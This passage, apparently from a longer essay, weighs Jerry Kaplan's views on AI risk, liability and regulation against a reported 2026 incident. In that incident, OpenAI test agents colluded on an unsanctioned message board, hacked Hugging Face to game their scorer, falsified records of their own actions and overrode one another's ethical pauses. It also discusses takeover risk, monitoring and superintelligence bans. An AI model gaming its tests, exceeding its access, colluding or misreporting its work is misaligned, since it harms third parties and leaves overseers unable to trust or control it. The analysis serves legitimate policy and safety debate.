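Pueyo answered that OpenAI, with about 750 people, already looked like a Manhattan Project. He also denied claiming that a machine would inexplicably develop its own goals. He sees the danger in the goals people give it, on purpose or by accident, because these do not fully match what people want.

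Kaplan then conceded that the risk of extinction "isn't zero", though he considered it very low. He said he had debated Bostrom in public and found him out of touch with how engineers build AI software. He also asked why an all-powerful machine would be impossible to reason with, and why it would destroy humanity to make paperclips. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Kaplan thought that at worst the machines would keep us around for biodiversity. Pueyo replied that people would be in the machine's way whatever its goal, because they would not want to lose control and the machine would know that. He considered even a 1% risk of extinction unacceptable.

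The concession is more careful than anything in the 2024 introduction, which calls the concern "vastly overblown", or in the 2026 essay, which calls the idea that machines would decide to exterminate us "preposterous". Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is very low but not zero should want to know how low it is.

Kaplan's best reply to Pueyo was about human feedback. Companies have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Kaplan took this as evidence that people can "socialize" AI, and he calls the process "finishing school". His reply addresses Pueyo's point, because the training is an attempt to correct the goal. But it still rewards whatever earns a good rating, and the boat-racing system also did what earned its reward.

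### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Writing in Persuasion the day after the news, Kaplan used the case to illustrate his view. He pointed out that OpenAI had disabled its safeguards and told the program to pursue advanced attacks. Once free, he wrote, the program "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than setting its own goals or going rogue.

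Two much fuller accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and three outside investigators from METR and the safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

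They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They said they joined because it would help the group's research into cheating, and they also showed a general inclination to help their peers.

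The agents were cheating because many of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. So the agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they kept going because they wrongly expected a further check, and all this work did not improve their scores.

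Kaplan was therefore wrong that the system simply finished its assigned task. He was also wrong that it "dutifully reported its results." At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. Kaplan could fairly point out that the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

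Kaplan's reading does explain the apparent motive. The agents showed an obsession with passing a test, which training had rewarded, and the investigators did not trace the attack to a wish for freedom. His reading also fits the effect of the missing safeguards, since he would expect human decisions to make a huge difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would try to compromise its surroundings during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get.

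But Kaplan's reading cannot explain why agents sacrificed their own tasks. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, because the results would help the others. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own task and instead sought access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek such resources, since they help with almost any goal. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned" with their assigned tasks, and as dangerous and undirected by any human.

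The case also bears on Kaplan's rule for HAL. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on despite having the rule. Other agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, so the "finishing school" training had worked on some of them.

None of this comes close to extinction. The agents got in each other's way and, in the period Wijk and colleagues studied, never found a general method of fooling the scorer. The investigation was also limited, because the investigators could not question the main model themselves, they left much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

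The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes collusion and sabotage that the company found in experiments on groups of its own Claude agents. The company warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to bad outcomes in a large group.

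Two years earlier, in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared the language models of the time with seven characteristics that might enable a takeover. Six are abilities, including strategizing, hacking and manipulating people, and the seventh is having dangerous goals. His simple formula estimates the chance of a takeover from the six abilities, then multiplies it by a factor for the goals. He concluded that the models fell well short and that stronger regulation could wait until warning signs appeared. OpenAI now calls the break-in a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, uses the same phrase in a personal essay (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*) and adds that it might be the last one we get.

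### Off switches

In the 2024 introduction, Kaplan says that off switches exist for machines that go haywire, and that building in proper circuit breakers "won't be hard to do". OpenAI had an off switch in July 2026, and once its staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the test runs and quarantined the main model.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know that the board existed. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one within days. OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's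 current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all comparable tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and the company eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic. Kaplan was right to recommend these circuit breakers, but they were harder to put in place than he expected. OpenAI says its response to the incident took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research at significant cost.

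Kaplan's remaining assurance is that building a machine able to wipe out humanity would be "a daunting task" and would probably require great intention. This may be true of a machine built for that purpose, but in one scenario Baum describes, nobody sets out to build one. Because it is profitable, firms hand more and more of the economy to AI, including the systems that run industry, the military and critical infrastructure. Eventually people lose oversight of the automation and can no longer remove it without major breakdowns and suffering. The off switches might still work, but using them would shut down the systems that people depend on to live.

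## Misuse, legal responsibility and regulation

Kaplan expects people to do damage with AI, on purpose or through bad design, and he wants rules to limit the damage. In the 2016 talk and again in the 2026 essay, he used the old joke that it takes a computer to really foul things up. He has also been asking since 2015 who should be held responsible when a machine does something its owner never expected.

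### The dangers Kaplan takes seriously

In his January 2024 interview with Publishers Weekly, Kaplan warned that authoritarian governments can use generative AI to spread disinformation and suppress dissent. He expected that new weapons would change the nature of war and that criminals would swindle people on an unprecedented scale. He and his wife had agreed on a "safe word" so that neither would give a banking PIN to a clone of the other's voice.

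Kaplan had already voiced some of these worries at the Carnegie Council in December 2016. He said that bots had spread much of the nonsense in that year's election, and that cameras had become so cheap that a central authority could, in principle, find anyone walking down a street. But the same technology can find a lost child, and he credited it with helping to identify the Boston Marathon bombers.

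His most original examples are about manners. Scalpers use software to buy concert tickets the instant they go on sale, and Kaplan thought that if fans could see robots cutting in line, they would be furious and demand a law. Congress passed one, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, that same month. He asked whether a self-driving car may take the parking spot you were waiting for, and whether delivery robots may crowd people off the sidewalk. He also imagined a cute robot begging for dollars with a little cup in Times Square, and said it would collect money all day even though it was really a vending machine. Most of these acts are minor when one person does them, but they become a problem when a machine can repeat them endlessly at almost no cost, because many customs depend on people having limited time and patience.

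Kaplan also worries about how wealth is distributed. In an earlier Carnegie Council talk, *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), he called income inequality in the United States "a national disgrace" and supported a guaranteed basic income.

Kaplan's main remedy for malicious uses, besides regulation, is more AI. He writes in the 2026 Persuasion essay that "benevolent AI" is the protection against malevolent AI. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to develop a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one. This is a good reason not to ban the underlying technology, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. The remedy looks better for software flaws, which Kaplan thinks an AI could fix almost as quickly as it found them, though users would still have to install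 the repairs.

### Who answers for the robot

After the December 2016 talk, listener George Holevas asked when a machine becomes a legal entity, as companies have. Kaplan said the book covered this in detail and answered briefly with an example in which someone sends their robot to Starbucks and it pushes a person off the sidewalk to their death. He said the owner bears some responsibility, but a murder charge "doesn't feel right" because the owner could not have predicted what the robot did.

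Kaplan compared the robot to a dog, whose owner is responsible in some circumstances, but not others, when it kills someone. He did not say which circumstances, but in many places it matters whether the owner knew the dog was dangerous. If courts applied that test to robots, much of the blame would probably move to the manufacturer, because it hears about accidents involving every robot it has sold, while the owner knows only one.

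Kaplan had told a longer version of the coffee story a year earlier, in his book *Humans Need Not Apply*. In *Officer, arrest that robot!*, an excerpt printed in Fortune, Kaplan (2015) imagines a robot that learns by watching people. It has seen a crowd applaud a man for subduing a purse snatcher. On its way to fetch a Frappuccino, it sees a man take a woman's purse, wrestles him to the ground and calls the police. The man and woman turn out to be a married couple arguing over car keys.

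When a robot causes harm, its owner may argue that the robot did it, while its manufacturer may argue that the company took every reasonable care and that nothing like this had happened in millions of hours of use. If both are right, nobody is liable, which Kaplan calls a "liability gap". In Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the law professor Mark Lemley says that the party now liable for harms such as a chatbot's advice on making explosives "might be nobody". He thinks we will probably want to change that.

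Kaplan's fictional judge fills the gap by punishing the robot. He orders its memory erased and gives the victim its services for twelve months. Kaplan argues that punishing a machine means interfering with its ability to reach its goals, just as a fine interferes with a company's goal of making money. In an undated video, *If Your Robot Commits Murder, Should You Go to Jail?*, he points out that prosecutors brought criminal charges against the oil company BP itself after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Governments can also revoke a company's license or have someone monitor it, and he thinks similar measures could work on robots.

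Kaplan told Holevas that "personhood" is legal shorthand for rights and responsibilities that go together. For example, a robot might have to pass the bar before it could do certain legal work, and it could be disbarred for misconduct. He expected the law to grant robots some kind of personhood eventually, "as a matter of expediency", but said this would not give them the right to marry.

Such a status would not show whether the robot is conscious. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and commit crimes, and nobody thinks it has feelings. The judge in Kaplan's story takes his precedent from the American slave codes, which treated enslaved people as property but punished them, rather than their owners, for crimes. They were conscious human beings, as Kaplan notes, yet the law denied them the rights of persons. The precedent is grim, and it shows that such a rule can benefit owners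 by shielding them from punishment.

The comparison with corporations has a practical weakness. A fine hurts a corporation because it has money that its managers and shareholders don't want to lose. Kaplan's robot owns nothing. When the judge gives it away for a year, the owner loses the use of it, so the penalty falls on the owner, but it never exceeds the robot's value. Robot personhood would then cap the owner's liability, and someone harmed by a cheap robot might get very little unless the law also required insurance.

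Disbarment is also difficult to apply to chatbots. Kaplan compares robots of the same model to identical twins, since each learns from its own experience. But a chatbot's many customers use copies of one neural network, which doesn't change as they use it. Disbarment would therefore have to cover every copy to have any effect, which would amount to a product recall.

His theory of punishment also fits badly with his later slogan that there is no "they". In 2015 Kaplan wrote that such machines "think and act based on their own experience", and that the coffee robot's owner isn't responsible because the robot is. In 2026 he wrote that if someone tells an AI to wipe out humanity, "that's on us". He could say that the robot only has assigned goals, such as fetching coffee. But he also expects punishment to deter the robot, so it must be able to foresee a penalty and change its plans to protect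 its goal. A machine that can do this could also plan to avoid getting caught. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, showed an interest in tampering with their records.

For self-driving cars, Kaplan gave a simpler answer in the January 2016 talk: if the car doesn't perform to standard, the manufacturer is responsible under product liability law. Members of Congress are now considering a similar approach to AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. A House draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties, even when nobody intended it, which would close the gap Kaplan identified without making robots legal persons.

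### What Kaplan wants from regulators

In the introduction to the 2024 book, Kaplan calls regulation of powerful AI systems "inevitable" but says it is far from clear how to keep the benefits while reducing the risks. He asks whether researchers should pause or take more measured steps, but does not answer the question there.

He is more specific in the 2026 Persuasion essay. He wants clear government standards, procedures that keep companies' costs down, and independent experts who can "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. He does not want to leave development to companies "gunning to drive each other out of business". He thinks the rules should limit what people may do with AI rather than ban the technology once it reaches "a certain threshold of capability".

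This program is stronger than it may seem, because a regulator who can "approve" a system can also refuse to. If the regulator refuses because the system is too good at hacking, it has banned a level of capability. Kaplan also needs a way to decide which systems count as "more powerful", so he still needs capability thresholds, even though he would have regulators judge systems case by case.

Limits on use would also miss some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI, and no customer was misusing a product. Of the measures in Kaplan's program, only monitoring could have helped, and he doesn't say whether it would begin before a company offers a system to the public.

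### Are car deaths a fair comparison?

Kaplan asks readers to judge AI as they judge other useful but dangerous technologies. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide. He puts the annual cost of crashes in the United States at $460 billion to $560 billion, or nearly $2 trillion including losses such as death and long-term disability. Society accepts this harm for conveniences such as driving to the grocery store. He adds that AI could save lives here, because self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80 to 90 percent.

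Two years earlier, in the 2024 book, Kaplan had used the same example for nearly the opposite purpose. He writes that we "foolishly accept a staggering toll in human life" from automobiles, and his remedy is "Don't do that."

The comparison works well for fraud, faulty medical advice or accidents with delivery robots. These harms happen in many separate cases, so regulators can count them, find the causes and tighten the rules, as they did with seat belts. They could not do this after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because people would be either gone or unable to correct the mistake.

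One could still try to compare the expected numbers of deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 80 years of car crashes at a million deaths a year. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, or about three days of crashes. Which expected toll is larger therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which Kaplan has called very low but not zero. This comparison leaves out everyone who would have been born later had extinction not occurred.

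Kaplan's better argument is that AI might help prevent other catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike, runaway climate change or the collapse of food supplies, so holding it back could also lead to deaths. Any decision to restrict AI should take those deaths into account. But most of the benefits he lists come from systems well short of superintelligence. He writes that researchers across Stanford are making faster progress thanks to "merely the current early wave" of AI. A ban on superintelligence alone would let them keep using those tools, if someone could write such a ban.

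### The dispute with Andrea Miotti

Kaplan thinks nobody can. His 2026 essay replies to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), which Persuasion had published a month before. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to keep AI under human control. He argues that the leading companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it, so governments should prohibit it at home and by treaty.

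Miotti considers such a treaty enforceable because advanced AI needs a huge industrial base. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and most of the leading designs come from the American firm NVIDIA. The data centers use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Countries in the treaty could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti wants countries to act quickly, because better algorithms and smaller chips may make secret projects possible within a few years.

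Kaplan objects that no clear test separates superintelligence from current AI, or research that leads to it from research that doesn't. He concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related work and take today's best systems off the market.

But laws often set a precise limit where no natural one exists. Drunk-driving laws, which Kaplan mentions in the same essay, set a limit for blood alcohol, although nobody passes from sober to drunk at exactly that number. Miotti had already helped draft a treaty with such a limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power, which people can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is.

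A cap would still be a crude tool. If developers learn to get more ability out of the same computing power, as Miotti expects, a limit that is safe today will be too high in a few years, and lowering it will restrict more projects that are harmless. Kaplan's fear of an overly broad ban is also reasonable. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalize AI that people already use.

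Kaplan also objects that data centers have many uses. A large one might be mining bitcoin, processing Amazon orders or running Zoom meetings. He compares treating every large data center as a superintelligence project to suspecting every speedboat near South America of smuggling drugs.

Miotti doesn't make that assumption. He writes that satellites can find the sites, and he wants a "trust but verify" system like those for nuclear weapons. Coast guards don't assume that every speedboat carries drugs either, but they stop and search some. Kaplan also says nothing about the supply of chips. That is the stronger half of Miotti's case, because records of who bought the most advanced AI chips would greatly narrow the search.

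The hard part comes after inspectors get inside, because permitted and forbidden AI work can use the same chips in the same building. Aaron Scher, who presented a treaty proposal based on research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. But Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that benign AI activities would be hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. Kaplan's objection is strong here, and stronger than it is against the use of satellites.

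If a single superintelligence would be a catastrophe, a treaty would have to prevent anyone from building one. This weakens Miotti's appeal to nuclear weapons, though Kaplan doesn't mention it. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, as Miotti points out, but several countries have built them since then, despite the treaty against their spread.

### The law in December 2026

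American law is still well short of both a ban and what Kaplan proposes. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration set out to remove obstacles to AI innovation, including regulation it considered burdensome, while the states kept passing laws. The table compares three of these state laws and one federal bill with the parts of Kaplan's phrase.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Kaplan's terms |
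|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | Monitor |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Monitor |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Monitor, and partly test |
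| MONITOR Act | Bill introduced December 3, 2026 | Federal approval before release | Monitor, test and approve |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It resembles California's law partly because Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with California's wording, as Transformer reported in *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The revenue threshold is another practical cutoff, since reaching $500 million doesn't in itself make a company dangerous.

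The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called the Illinois law the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) described the law as the strongest framework in the country. But auditing a company differs from testing each new model, and none of the three laws makes a developer wait for permission.

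*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. It compares the bill with the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the three. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

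Of the four measures in the table, the MONITOR Act comes closest to Kaplan's proposal, although its sponsor sees the danger very differently. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator writes of "rogue collusive AI agents" and describes recent events as science fiction come to life. He also praises independent monitors inside the companies, who could cover accidents that happen before release. People can evidently support requiring approval for powerful systems without agreeing on whether machines might take over.

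### Three predictions

Three of the fifteen predictions in the 2024 introduction concern regulation, testing and open models. The safest, which Kaplan calls "a gimme", is that people would develop rules and tools to "attempt to mitigate" the worst dangers of generative AI. It has come true. His example was objectionable content flooding social media, which he compared to email spam. The state laws in the table instead address the safety practices of the largest developers.

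He also predicted a new industry of private and public quality-control organizations that would formally test whether AI systems behave acceptably and deliver the promised benefits. This is partly true. METR is a private example, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a public one, has reported on an Anthropic model that took on "multiple fake identities". But in September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen complained to Senate leaders that companies' commitments to transparency were still voluntary, and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Safety testing is therefore growing quickly, but the prediction about promised benefits is harder to judge because these audits are about safety.

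The boldest of the three forecasts was that free or cheap open models would perform about as well as those of the big companies. Anyone can now download capable models for free, though they still trail the best closed ones. The size of the gap remains in dispute, as the title of Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) suggests. Kaplan deserves most of the credit for this forecast, which many people doubted when a few companies dominated the field. He was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected the big companies to stay competitive by giving their systems away, but the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain closed.

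Open models also make Kaplan's regulatory program harder to carry out. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous, but cannot recall every downloaded copy of an open one. American approval rules would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open model abroad. A model somewhat behind the best may be good enough for the fraud and propaganda that worry him most.
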